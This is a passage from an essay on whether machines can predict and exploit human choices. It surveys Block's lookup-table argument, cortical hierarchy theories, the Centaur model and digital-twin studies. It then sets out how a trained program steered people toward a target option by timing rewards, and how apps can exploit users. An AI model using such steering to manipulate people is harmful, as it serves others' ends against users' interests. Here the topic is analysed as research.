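The philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981 that somebody had filled in such a table anyway. In his thought experiment, programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which at least one side talks sense throughout. An interrogator types a line, and the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that line and sends back the next line. When the interrogator replies, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. It would do as well as a person in Turing's game just by looking things up.

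Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the list. It follows that behaviour can't settle whether something is intelligent, because a person and the machine could behave alike even though only the person is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses the name psychologism for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the argument and claims that it is the machine's linguistic behaviour that shows it to be unintelligent.

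Even if Block is right, that doesn't make any of the four premises false. A list of one woman's replies would still emulate her conversation, and premise 4 would work equally well whether the machine looked up a probability or calculated it. Block's argument is a reason not to infer that a machine has purposes of its own from how well it imitates people, but that inference is not part of the argument about exploitation.

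He knew that nobody could build the machine, but didn't think this mattered to a point about what intelligence is. It matters a great deal to premise 2, though, because a machine that fits in the universe can't store a list of every answer. It has to produce most of its answers from something much smaller than the list, and by Dennett's test, that is possible only if there is a pattern to find.

### What a hierarchy adds

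Suppose Tomas has 20 regular errands, each built from some of 100 simple steps such as unlocking his bicycle, queuing and paying. If he does five errands in an afternoon, in any order and with repeats, there are 20^5 = 3.2 million possible sequences. A flat table needs a row for each sequence, whereas a hierarchy needs 100 recognisers for the steps and 20 for the errands, plus a record of which errands tend to follow which.

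Saving memory also makes learning faster. If the fish shop stops taking cash, the flat table is out of date for every afternoon that includes the shop. The hierarchy has to change only one step in one errand, and it can then recognise afternoons that Tomas has never had.

In a 2017 review, Tomaso Poggio, Hrushikesh Mhaskar and colleagues quantified when deep networks need fewer units than shallow ones. They considered functions of n inputs that are built up in pairs, so that two inputs combine into one intermediate result, two intermediate results combine into another, and so on. If ε is the acceptable error and m measures how smooth the function is, then, leaving out constants, a network with one intermediate layer needs up to about ε^(−n/m) units, while a layered network with the matching structure needs about (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m). With eight inputs, m = 1 and an error of 0.1, the first formula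 gives 100 million units and the second gives 700.

The result depends on the world really being built from parts in this way. It also shows only that a small network exists, not whether training will find it. The saving would be much smaller for behaviour in which every detail of the past changed the meaning of every other detail. Human behaviour is presumably somewhere in between. Paying for fish is much the same act on a birthday as on any other day, but arriving late can mean something different on a wedding anniversary.

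### Kurzweil's and Hawkins's theories of the cortex

Kurzweil thinks that the brain works this way. His pattern recognition theory of mind concerns the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he says is responsible for perception, memory and critical thinking. In *How to Create a Mind*, he argues that one mechanism, repeated hundreds of millions of times, accounts for all the variety of human thought. He compares the neocortex to a forest, which is hopelessly complicated when described branch by branch but follows a few simple principles as a whole.

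He estimates that there are about 300 million of these modules, each with roughly 100 neurons. A module receives signals from modules below it, each indicating that some part of a pattern is present. The module weights each part by importance and stores the part's expected size and how much that size varies. If enough of the pattern is present, it sends a signal up to the modules that use its pattern as a part.

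Signals also travel down the hierarchy. In Kurzweil's example, once a module for the word "apple" has received A, P, P and L, it sends a signal that makes the modules for E easier to set off, so that a smudged E is enough. Other signals from above make a module harder to set off when its pattern is unlikely.

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer before turning to neuroscience, had published a similar theory in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee. In his memory-prediction framework, which puts more weight on time, each region of the cortex learns which patterns usually follow one another. When a region recognises a sequence, it passes a name for the whole sequence up to the next region and passes down a prediction of what comes next. As long as the predictions are correct, little information needs to go further up. If someone moved your doorknob an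 inch while you were out, your hand would find it in the wrong place, and the mismatch would be passed up until it reached a region that could account for it.

Hawkins thought that the same machinery produces action. It breaks a plan to leave the house into a sequence of smaller acts and then into movements, much as it breaks the expectation of a melody into notes. He later moved away from a strict hierarchy. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he proposed that each of many thousands of small columns in the cortex learns models of whole objects, and that the columns reach agreement by something like a vote.

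### Objections to Kurzweil's theory

The psychologist Gary Marcus reviewed Kurzweil's book in the *New Yorker* in 2012 and wrote that its theory was neither new nor tested. He said engineers had already built many hierarchical pattern recognisers, but none worked well outside narrow tasks such as reading postcodes. That summer Google had trained a very large one on ten million YouTube videos, and it learned to detect cats. When it had to sort pictures into about twenty thousand categories, it was right 15.8% of the time.

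This was a fair complaint about Kurzweil's evidence but a poor forecast about layered machines, since much larger networks of the same broad family now hold long conversations and write working software. Their success doesn't confirm Kurzweil's account of the brain, because the theory is so loose that almost any layered learner would fit it, and it makes few predictions that an experiment could prove wrong.

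Kurzweil offers some evidence that the cortex uses one general method. In people born blind, brain scans show the region that normally handles vision responding to language. This makes it more plausible that the regions are interchangeable, but it doesn't show what each region does.

The philosopher Colin McGinn objected in the *New York Review of Books* in 2013 that much of the mind isn't pattern recognition. Recognising an apple seems different from wanting it or intending to steal it. Kurzweil answers that motives come from older parts of the brain, which supply pleasure and fear, while the neocortex works out how to get pleasure and avoid fear. He adds that designers would have to give an artificial neocortex its goals.

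McGinn's point about the theory of mind is correct, but it does not weaken premise 2, because a machine can learn to recognise that somebody wants an apple without wanting one itself. Under premise 4, the machine's objective already comes from a source other than its predictions.

### From movements to purposes

James Kilner, Karl Friston and Chris Frith proposed a hierarchy for purposes themselves in *Predictive coding: an account of the mirror neuron system* (2007). They wanted to explain how we can tell why someone is doing something when the same movement can serve opposite ends. Their example, taken from the philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, is Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, who are the same man and cut people with a scalpel in exactly the same way.

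| Level | Dr Jekyll | Mr Hyde |
|---|---|---|
| Muscles | The same contractions | The same contractions |
| Movement | The same path of the hand | The same path of the hand |
| Immediate goal | To grasp the scalpel and cut | To grasp the scalpel and cut |
| Long-term goal | To cure | To hurt |

On their account, each level of the observer's brain predicts what is happening at the level below. The lower level sends back only the prediction error, the part the prediction got wrong, and the higher level revises its guess until the errors throughout the hierarchy are as small as possible. The observer can't tell Jekyll from Hyde by the movements alone, so he has to use the surroundings. In an operating theatre, the guess that the man means to hurt the patient fails to explain much of what the observer sees, including the presence of nurses.

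Daniel Wolpert, Kenji Doya and Mitsuo Kawato had already set out a more explicit model, called HMOSAIC, in 2003. It consists of many pairs of modules. In each pair, a predictor forecasts what a movement will lead to and a controller produces the movement. When we watch somebody else, our own predictors run on what we see, and the ones that forecast best indicate what the other person is doing. The model gives each predictor a share of the credit:

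share is proportional to prior × exp(−error² / 2σ²)

The number σ measures how much error the model tolerates. Suppose someone in a café reaches for a cup. The predictor for drinking misses the hand's position by 1 cm, and the one for clearing the table misses it by 2 cm. With σ = 1 cm and equal priors, drinking gets a share of 0.82 and clearing 0.18.

The shares then go up to a higher level, whose modules learn which acts usually follow one another and send priors back down. If the person has just cleared two other tables, the prior for drinking may be only 0.2. The same movement then gives drinking a share of 0.53, and one more centimetre of movement could raise that share or push it below half.

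Both papers propose how a hierarchy could represent purposes, but neither tested its proposal on anything as complicated as a career or a marriage. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants also still applies. To infer purposes from behaviour, a hierarchy relies on the added assumption that people usually perform acts because those acts serve larger ones, which most of us also assume about the man with the scalpel.

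### Layers in present networks and in brains

Present language models also have layers, but nobody assigns particular layers to letters, words or goals. Designers fix the number of layers and the connections between them. Training then adjusts the strengths of billions of connections together, in small steps that reduce the error in predicting the next piece of text. Centaur, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, learned this way.

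The result differs from Kurzweil's picture in two main ways. He gives each pattern its own module, with spare copies, whereas a network typically spreads a pattern over many units and uses each unit for many patterns. His hierarchy also sends signals downwards, such as the message from "apple" to E, but signals in a language model travel only upwards through its layers while it computes the next word, though each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

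In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Ariel Goldstein, Uri Hasson and colleagues compared these layers with the brain. Nine patients, who had electrodes on the surface of their brains as part of their treatment for epilepsy, listened to a half-hour podcast. For every word, the researchers used the activity in each layer of a language model to predict the electrical signals around the moment the patient heard it. In areas important for language, the deeper the layer, the later the brain activity it predicted best.

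So the brain seems to go through something like the model's sequence of layers, but spread out over time. This match is a correlation, and two systems can pass through similar stages while computing them quite differently. But the model learned the order of its layers from training on text, and it would be surprising if that order had nothing to do with how people process language.

Another 2025 study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, is more relevant to purposes. The researchers traced what happened inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. One first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, the researchers found internal activity that represented the word "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line, ending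 in "habit". When they put in activity for "green" instead, the line ended in "green".

The model had therefore represented how the line would end and used that to select the earlier words, although its designers had built no level for goals. The researchers changed the activity and the line changed, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But their method gave a satisfactory explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the plan covered a single line of verse. A person's plans can take twenty years, and few records of anyone's behaviour cover that long a period.

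## How well trained models reproduce human choices

Premise 2 can be tested by training a machine on some records of people's choices and checking how well it predicts the rest. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this with the language model Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

The researchers first built Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Many of the experiments are small games in which people choose between slot machines with unknown payouts, pick one of two gambles, memorise lists or learn to sort shapes. In one game, the participant has to learn which kind of tree grows best in each of two gardens. The researchers turned every session into text. For the tree game, the text contains the instructions, each tree the participant saw, the key she pressed and the points she got.

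### Training and testing Centaur

Centaur is based on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Binz and colleagues left these unchanged and added a small correction to each layer. A layer multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, and the correction is a second table, made by multiplying a tall, thin table by a short, wide one. A 1,000-by-1,000 table holds a million numbers, but a 1,000-by-8 table and an 8-by-1,000 table hold only 16,000 between them. The dimension they share, 8 in this example, is called the rank. Training adjusted the corrections so that the model gave a higher probability to the keys people had actually pressed, and did not count its predictions of other words in the text. The corrections added 0.15% to the model's parameters, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

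The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. A model that always gives that choice a probability of 1 scores 0, and one that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Model | Error on new participants | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
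|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The last column is exp(−error), the geometric mean of the probabilities. Centaur's small gain on each choice multiplies over many choices, so with these errors it would give a typical run of 100 choices a probability about 160,000 times higher than the specialised models would.

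In all but one experiment, Centaur outperformed the specialised models, which psychologists had built for particular kinds of task, such as choosing between gambles. But the comparison gave Centaur a slight advantage, because Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from her earlier choices in the session.

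Predicting new people's choices in familiar games is a fairly easy test, so the researchers also changed the games. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships that fly to planets in search of treasure. When magic carpets replaced the spaceships, Centaur's error was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a cognitive model fitted to the spaceship game. Psych-101 has no games with three slot machines. On one, Centaur's error was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for a cognitive model fitted to a game with two. Assigning equal probability to the three options gives an error of 1.10, so the cognitive model barely transferred to the new game.

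Centaur did less well on logic problems based on the American law school admission test, a kind of task the researchers had kept out of the training data. The extra training reduced the error from Llama's 1.92 to 1.65. But an error of 1.65 means that the typical probability Centaur assigned to people's actual choices was 0.19, about the same as guessing evenly among five answers.

In all these tests, Centaur predicted each choice after seeing the participant's real earlier choices. An imitator has to continue from its own earlier choices, so its mistakes may accumulate. Binz and colleagues therefore let Centaur play three games on its own. In a game with two slot machines, it averaged 54.12 points and people averaged 52.78, with almost the same spread. In the spaceship game, some people repeat choices that were just rewarded, some work out which ship usually reaches which planet, and some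 mix the two. Centaur's simulated players covered the same range. In the last game, participants predicted the moves of other players. Centaur got 64% right when those players were human and 35% when they were artificial, roughly the same as the human participants.

This is good evidence that a machine can emulate a population of players in such games, though none of the simulated players was a copy of a particular person.

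### Missing limits and possible shortcuts

Many psychologists were unimpressed by Centaur. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests by Bowers and his colleagues in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. According to a 2025 news report in *Science*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and it could produce a reaction time of one millisecond. No human can react that fast, because a signal takes far longer to get from the eye to the hand.

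In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur lacks even the most basic constraints on human thinking, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. They also complain that nobody had run severe tests on it, meaning tests of the effects that psychological theories disagree about.

The result on reaction times is less damaging to Centaur than it sounds, because Centaur only produces text, and a reaction time it reports is generated text rather than a measured time. Binz and colleagues had instead measured how evenly Centaur's probabilities were spread across the options in each choice. People took longer over choices where the spread was more even, and this measure predicted their response times better than the same measure taken from Llama or from the cognitive models.

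The 256 digits are a more serious problem. A machine that doesn't share our limits has to learn their effects from examples. The records probably contain little from which it could learn that people can't recall 256 digits, because hardly any psychologist has run a test with such an obvious result. This doesn't refute premise 2, which requires only that a machine can learn the regularities, but the regularities Centaur learned hold only near the situations in its data.

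Liu and Ding (2025) raised a different worry in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, that Centaur might be using shortcuts. A person who has pressed J five times in a row may well press it again, and a model can learn this without understanding the game. They tested this by changing the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one condition they removed the instructions, in another they replaced them with an order to answer J every time, and in a third they removed everything except the participant's previous choices.

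Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks when given no instructions or the misleading ones, and on two when given only the previous choices. It did worse in all of these conditions than with the original text. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The first half of that conclusion seems fair, but the tests give weaker support to the second. A session in the garden game still describes each tree, the key the participant pressed, the points she got and the points the other key would have earned. A human reader could work out most of the rules from that. The people whose choices Centaur had to predict had also never seen the misleading instruction, so a model that obeyed it would have predicted their choices badly. Ignoring the instruction was right if the aim was prediction, but would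 be a failure if the aim was to imitate someone who had read it.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed parts of the text more systematically. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

retention = (ln k − error with the changed text) / (ln k − error with the original text)

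k is the number of options, and ln k is the error of an even guess. If there are two options, ln k is 0.69. If a model's error then rises from 0.52 to 0.60, its retention is (0.69 − 0.60) / (0.69 − 0.52), or about 0.5, so it has lost about half of its advantage over an even guess.

| What the model could read | Retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the full instructions | 0.84 |
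| The same layout, with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only the previous choices and a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions took away little of what the models had learned, as Liu and Ding had found. Replacing what participants saw and what happened to them with placeholders took away nearly all of it. Oh and Gobet give this loss as 75.7% in their abstract, but in their calculation that figure is the placeholders' share of the total fall in the score, from 1.00 to −0.26. The score was already below zero after that step, so by their own measure the models had kept none of what they had learned.

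A model that lacked information could score 0 by giving every option the same probability. A score below 0 means the models put too much probability on wrong options, presumably because their training data contained no such odd texts. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much the missing content helps prediction. Still, the models did use the content, since they scored lower when placeholders replaced it.

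Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier rounds. This hardly changed the predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and the sets of objects are unrelated. It did change them in a task where people choose between money now and more money later, and each offer depends on the previous answer. So the models had learned to use order only where it carries information, which would be surprising if they merely continued runs of Js.

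### Model size and the noise ceiling

Oh and Gobet's models ranged from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, all much smaller than Centaur. On new participants in familiar experiments, size made little difference. Going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters within one family of models reduced the error by 0.019, while training on Psych-101 reduced it by 0.188 on average. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the researchers' own copy of Centaur if its corrections had rank 32 or more. At rank 8, which Binz and colleagues had used, a model needed about 3 billion parameters to match it.

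Eight models had errors between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments. On eighteen experiments that were not in Psych-101, their errors ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family did best. This makes sense if the regularities in a familiar game are simple enough for a small model to learn, while a new game requires general knowledge that only a larger model has.

The models may have performed so similarly on the familiar experiments because they had reached the noise ceiling, the best prediction any model could make given how variable people's answers are. Suppose Tomas has soup for lunch on 80% of working days and a sandwich on the rest, with nothing to indicate which he will choose. The best strategy is to predict soup every day and be right 80% of the time. The lowest possible error is −0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about 0.50. A model that scores 0.50 therefore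 has nothing more to learn about Tomas's choices, even though it is wrong on one day in five.

Without a noise ceiling, it is hard to tell whether predictions are poor because of the model or because the person is unpredictable. Oh and Gobet suggest using small trained models to estimate this ceiling. If a psychologist's theory predicts much worse than such a model, the theory has missed a regularity in people's behaviour.

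They caution that all their models learned by the same method, which may be unable to extract some of the structure in the data. In that case, the models would bunch together below the true ceiling. They trust the estimate only for the kinds of experiment that Psych-101 covers. More data also still helped a little. Each doubling of the number of participants reduced the largest model's error, though the reduction shrank each time, from 0.016 at the first doubling to 0.008 at the fourth.

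Survey researchers usually estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach by asking people the same questions twice and measuring how often their answers match. This estimate can be too low. Suppose Tomas chooses one lunch 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, independently each day. His lunches on two days match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a model that always predicts his usual lunch is right 80% of the time. A model that agrees with people as often as they agree with themselves may therefore still have room to improve.

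### From populations to individuals

Someone who wants to exploit Tomas needs to know what he will do, which may not be what most people do. Psych-101 doesn't help much with this because it doesn't track individuals across experiments. Other researchers have tried to build a "digital twin" of a person by giving a language model a long record of her answers and asking it to answer new questions as she would.

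For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. A computer interviewed each of them aloud for about two hours about their lives and opinions. They then filled in surveys and played games for real money, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the first version of this work, language model simulations of the participants predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers. The researchers have since repeated the simulations with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5.

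| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, sex, race and politics were hardly better than giving the same answer for everybody. Using the interview and the survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between that level and the consistency of people's own answers. A smaller model did better still, at 75.2%, after the researchers trained it on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions.

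The twins were no better than guesses based on demographics at predicting how people played games for money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey and 0.27 with demographics alone, while people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The simulated players came closer than real people to the choices that would earn them the most. People's descriptions of themselves seem to predict their other statements well, but so far they have been a poor guide to what people do with money, which matters more to an exploiter who wants to sell something.

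Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using an existing group of over 2,000 people who had each answered more than 500 questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) had reported that these people's digital twins matched their answers 71.72% of the time, compared with 81.72% when the people answered the same questions again. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on matters such as sharing news articles, fairness and applying for jobs, and asked the twins the same questions.

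Accuracy here is 1 minus the distance between a twin's answer and its human's, as a fraction of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Twins with the full record scored 0.748 and twins with only demographic details scored 0.746, so the 500 questions added almost nothing on this measure. A language model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

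For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also correlated the twins' answers with the people's. The average correlation was 0.20 when the twins were given the full record, 0.145 when they were given only demographics and 0.08 when they were given no information. The full record therefore made the twins' answers only slightly better at distinguishing between people. A correlation of 0.20 means that a twin's answer accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

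Park and colleagues had earlier reported much higher correlations, but they compared each twin with its human across many questions. Nearly everyone agrees strongly that they love their family and weakly, if at all, that they enjoy paying tax. A twin that gave these same answers for everybody would correlate well with each person, yet it couldn't tell any two people apart. Peng and colleagues compared people on one question at a time, which is closer to what a seller needs to decide who should get an offer.

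Their study is from 2025, and a newer model might do better. But the new questions also differed more from the old ones than in Park and colleagues' survey, which probably explains much of the result. The twins also erred systematically, being too similar to one another, relying on stereotypes, and behaving more rationally than people do.

Part of the problem is that a model can predict individuals better by misrepresenting the population. Suppose 70% of people choose A and nothing else is known about them. A model that always predicts A is right 70% of the time, but nobody in its simulated population chooses B. A model that predicts A for a random 70% of people and B for the rest reproduces the mix, but is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off among 20 language models, including some of the strongest of 2026.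 General models tended to understate how much people differ. Models trained on behavioural data preserved the differences better but often predicted individuals less well. Huang and colleagues improved both by training a model on more varied data.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes work with Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. Researchers found that the later stages of training, which turn a language model into a chat assistant, make it less like people. Telling such an assistant to play a particular person didn't improve its predictions about individuals.

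*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) used what people did in one game to predict what they would do in another, without relying on self-description or role-play. About 600 people each played several of twelve games. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 and then on these new data, and tested it on people left out of the training data. They compared its predictions when it was given the person's own record from the first game, another person's record from that game, or no record.

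| Game to predict | Error with own record | Error with a stranger's record | Error with no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Risk and delay | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Categories and estimates | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Cooperation and sharing | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

The stranger's record has the same layout and comes from the same game, so if the model did better with the person's own record, it must have used something specific to that person. The difference was largest for risk and delay, where the person's own record raised the typical probability of their actual choice by about 7%. For categories and estimates, the increase was less than 1%.

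This is the clearest evidence so far that a machine can learn something about a person from her behaviour in one setting and use it in another. The effect is modest, and Asano and colleagues got smaller gains on games that they had left out of the training. Their players made a few hundred choices each, while a large online shop may have thousands of records of one customer. These experiments don't show how much more such a shop could learn.

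### Inferring beliefs and acting on them

A model can predict choices without representing anyone's beliefs, but some responses are hard to predict that way. In one kind of story psychologists use to test whether children understand beliefs, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but can't see inside. Children who understand that Sam can be wrong will say she expects chocolate. Adults reason about other people's beliefs all the time, and inverse planning is one attempt to formalise that reasoning.

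Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that the language model GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" that she cannot see into, and the model has to predict what she believes is inside. To get credit, it also had to answer correctly when Sam knew the truth and when the popcorn and the chocolate were swapped. Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 why such checks are necessary. When he made the bag transparent, an older model, GPT-3.5, still answered that Sam believed it was full of chocolate, apparently because it had learned how these stories usually go.

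Yuling Gu and colleagues found a different weakness in 2024 using a set of stories called *SimpleToM*. GPT-4o could work out what a person knew, but didn't reliably use this to predict what the person would do. In one story, a tin of crisps in a supermarket has gone mouldy inside, and Mary picks it up and walks to the till. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that the shopper in such a story was unaware of the problem. When the researchers asked what she would do next, it was right only about half the time, and often predicted that she would complain about mould she couldn't see. Its predictions improved sharply when the researchers gave it its own earlier answer about what she knew.

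In 2025 Matthew Riemer and colleagues drew a similar distinction between predicting another player and adapting to him. If your opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, you should predict rock and play paper. Language models were often better at predicting the other player's move than at choosing their own move in response.

These results come from older models, so the failure rates shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. Huang and colleagues' benchmark includes a more demanding test of acting on a prediction. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Perfect reasoners would all pick 0, but if real people average 36, the winning number is 24 and picking 0 loses. The language models play against the recorded choices of real people, so to win they must judge correctly how far those people fall short of perfect reasoning.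 Huang and colleagues found the benchmark as a whole challenging for every model, though Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did best.

The gap between predicting and acting is less of an obstacle to premise 4 than it might seem. A shop can use the language model only to estimate the probabilities of a customer's choices, and have an ordinary program consistently choose the offer based on those estimates.

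### Predicting and explaining

Much of the disagreement about Centaur is about what psychology is for. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out that a theory of memory rules out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the true one if it were in the training data. Orr and colleagues infer that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", and that its success does little to explain why people forget.

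A good fit doesn't show that a model works the way people do. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of the spaceship game but no training on it. These models fit human players' choices almost as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, write that a model may fit well on average but fail on the one comparison the study was designed to make. They think such models can still be useful for explanation, and recommend comparing several that differ in known ways to find out which feature is necessary for the human-like result.

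A predictive model can also help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than the original study's theories, but Centaur predicted them better still. The researchers examined the choices that Centaur got right and the rule got wrong. In all of them, people had followed the more reliable expert over the majority. A rule that weighed both considerations then predicted choices as well as Centaur did, in a form that psychologists could read.

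Premise 3 requires the machine to predict people's choices, but not to explain them. The predictions must cover how people respond to the machine's own actions, so experiments are more useful here than a record of Tomas's shopping. Researchers decide what people see in an experiment, so a model trained on the results learns how choices depend on what is offered. Centaur and similar models are therefore the kind of response model that Premise 3 requires, although they have learned mostly from games played for points or small sums.

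Explanation becomes valuable when the machine tries something nobody has tried before, and a search for the most profitable action tends to lead to such actions. Suppose a computer compares 1,000 possible messages, and its estimates of how many people will respond to each are right on average but sometimes too high or too low. The message with the highest estimate will usually be one whose estimate was too high. The more freely the computer can search, the more likely it is to choose something like the 256 digits, a case where it predicts people's responses confidently but wrongly.

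## Using a model of choice to steer people

Researchers can test premises 3 and 4 together by building a program that predicts how people will respond to its actions, giving it an objective, and seeing whether strangers then do what the objective requires. If they do, the program has exploited them in the sense used here, which is broader than the everyday one.

### Exploiting, informing, helping and trading

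In everyday speech, exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in 1996 that both sides can gain from exploitation and consent to it. A stranded motorist who pays ten times the usual price for a tow is still better off than if nobody had come. In the wider sense, whether someone is exploited depends only on whose ends their responses serve, not on fairness.

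We can tell exploitation from informing or helping by asking what would make the machine act differently. Suppose a traveller asks a station's computer about the last train. If the computer is only informing her, it answers "10.40" whatever she is going to do next. If it is helping her, it may predict that she will lose track of time and send a reminder at 10.15, but not if she has decided to stay in town. If it is exploiting her, it sends whichever message is most likely to sell her a room in the station hotel, and her plans matter only because they affect the sale.

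Trading can overlap with exploitation. A kiosk that sells everyone the same coffee at the same price trades without predicting what any customer will do. If it predicts which customers will pay more and charges them more, it is also exploiting them, even if they think the coffee is worth the money.

A harder case is a free language app that earns money from advertisements whenever someone opens it. Marta wants to learn Spanish and has asked the app to nag her. It learns that she responds best to warnings that she is about to lose her 90-day streak, so it sends her one every evening. She practises, as she wanted to, and the company earns its advertising money. We can't tell from her behaviour on those evenings whether the app is helping or exploiting her, because it would send the same message for either purpose.

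The difference appears when the two goals conflict. Suppose a grammar exercise would teach Marta more, but an easy quiz would make her slightly more likely to come back tomorrow. If the app would choose the quiz, it has been exploiting her even on the evenings when she benefited.

### A network that stands in for people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) gave the first clear demonstration of steering people with a learned model. They first trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it, to predict people's choices in a simple game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program to steer the network's choices. Training on people would have been far too slow because the program needed hundreds of thousands of training steps. The trained program then played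 against new people. At this stage, the network only summarized what each person had done, and the program used that summary to choose its next action.

In one game, players chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. A smiling face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had won nothing. Before each choice, the program decided whether each square would pay. Its objective was to make players choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

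The program had to put exactly 25 rewards behind each square, so it couldn't steer people simply by putting all the rewards behind the target. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on the choices of 484 people, then had 157 new people play against the program. These new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares have equal rewards.

The program did this by controlling which rewards people found. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of choosing the target on each of 25 trials, and the program puts a reward behind each square every time. On average, she will find 22.5 rewards behind the target and 2.5 behind the other square. In her experience, the target will have produced nine times as many rewards, even though both squares held the same number.

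Simulated games showed how the program got players into this position. It began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled there, the program rewarded the target only now and then, which was enough to keep her choosing it, and used up the other square's rewards when she was unlikely to choose that square. If she tried the other square, the program briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after finding nothing behind the other square, so the program put a reward behind the other square just as they left it.

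The network that made this possible had only ten units, according to the supplement to the paper by Dezfouli and colleagues, and the networks for the two other games had eight and three. A model can apparently be useful for steering people in a narrow task even if it contains little information about them.

### How much the model matters

The program's success depended on modeling the right kind of player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a steering program against a network that had learned from a Q-learner instead of people. A Q-learner is a simple program that estimates how well each option pays and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. The researchers then swapped the two steering programs' opponents.

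| Steering program trained against | Target choices by the network imitating a Q-learner | Target choices by the network imitating people |
|---|---|---|
| The network imitating a Q-learner | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| The network imitating people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

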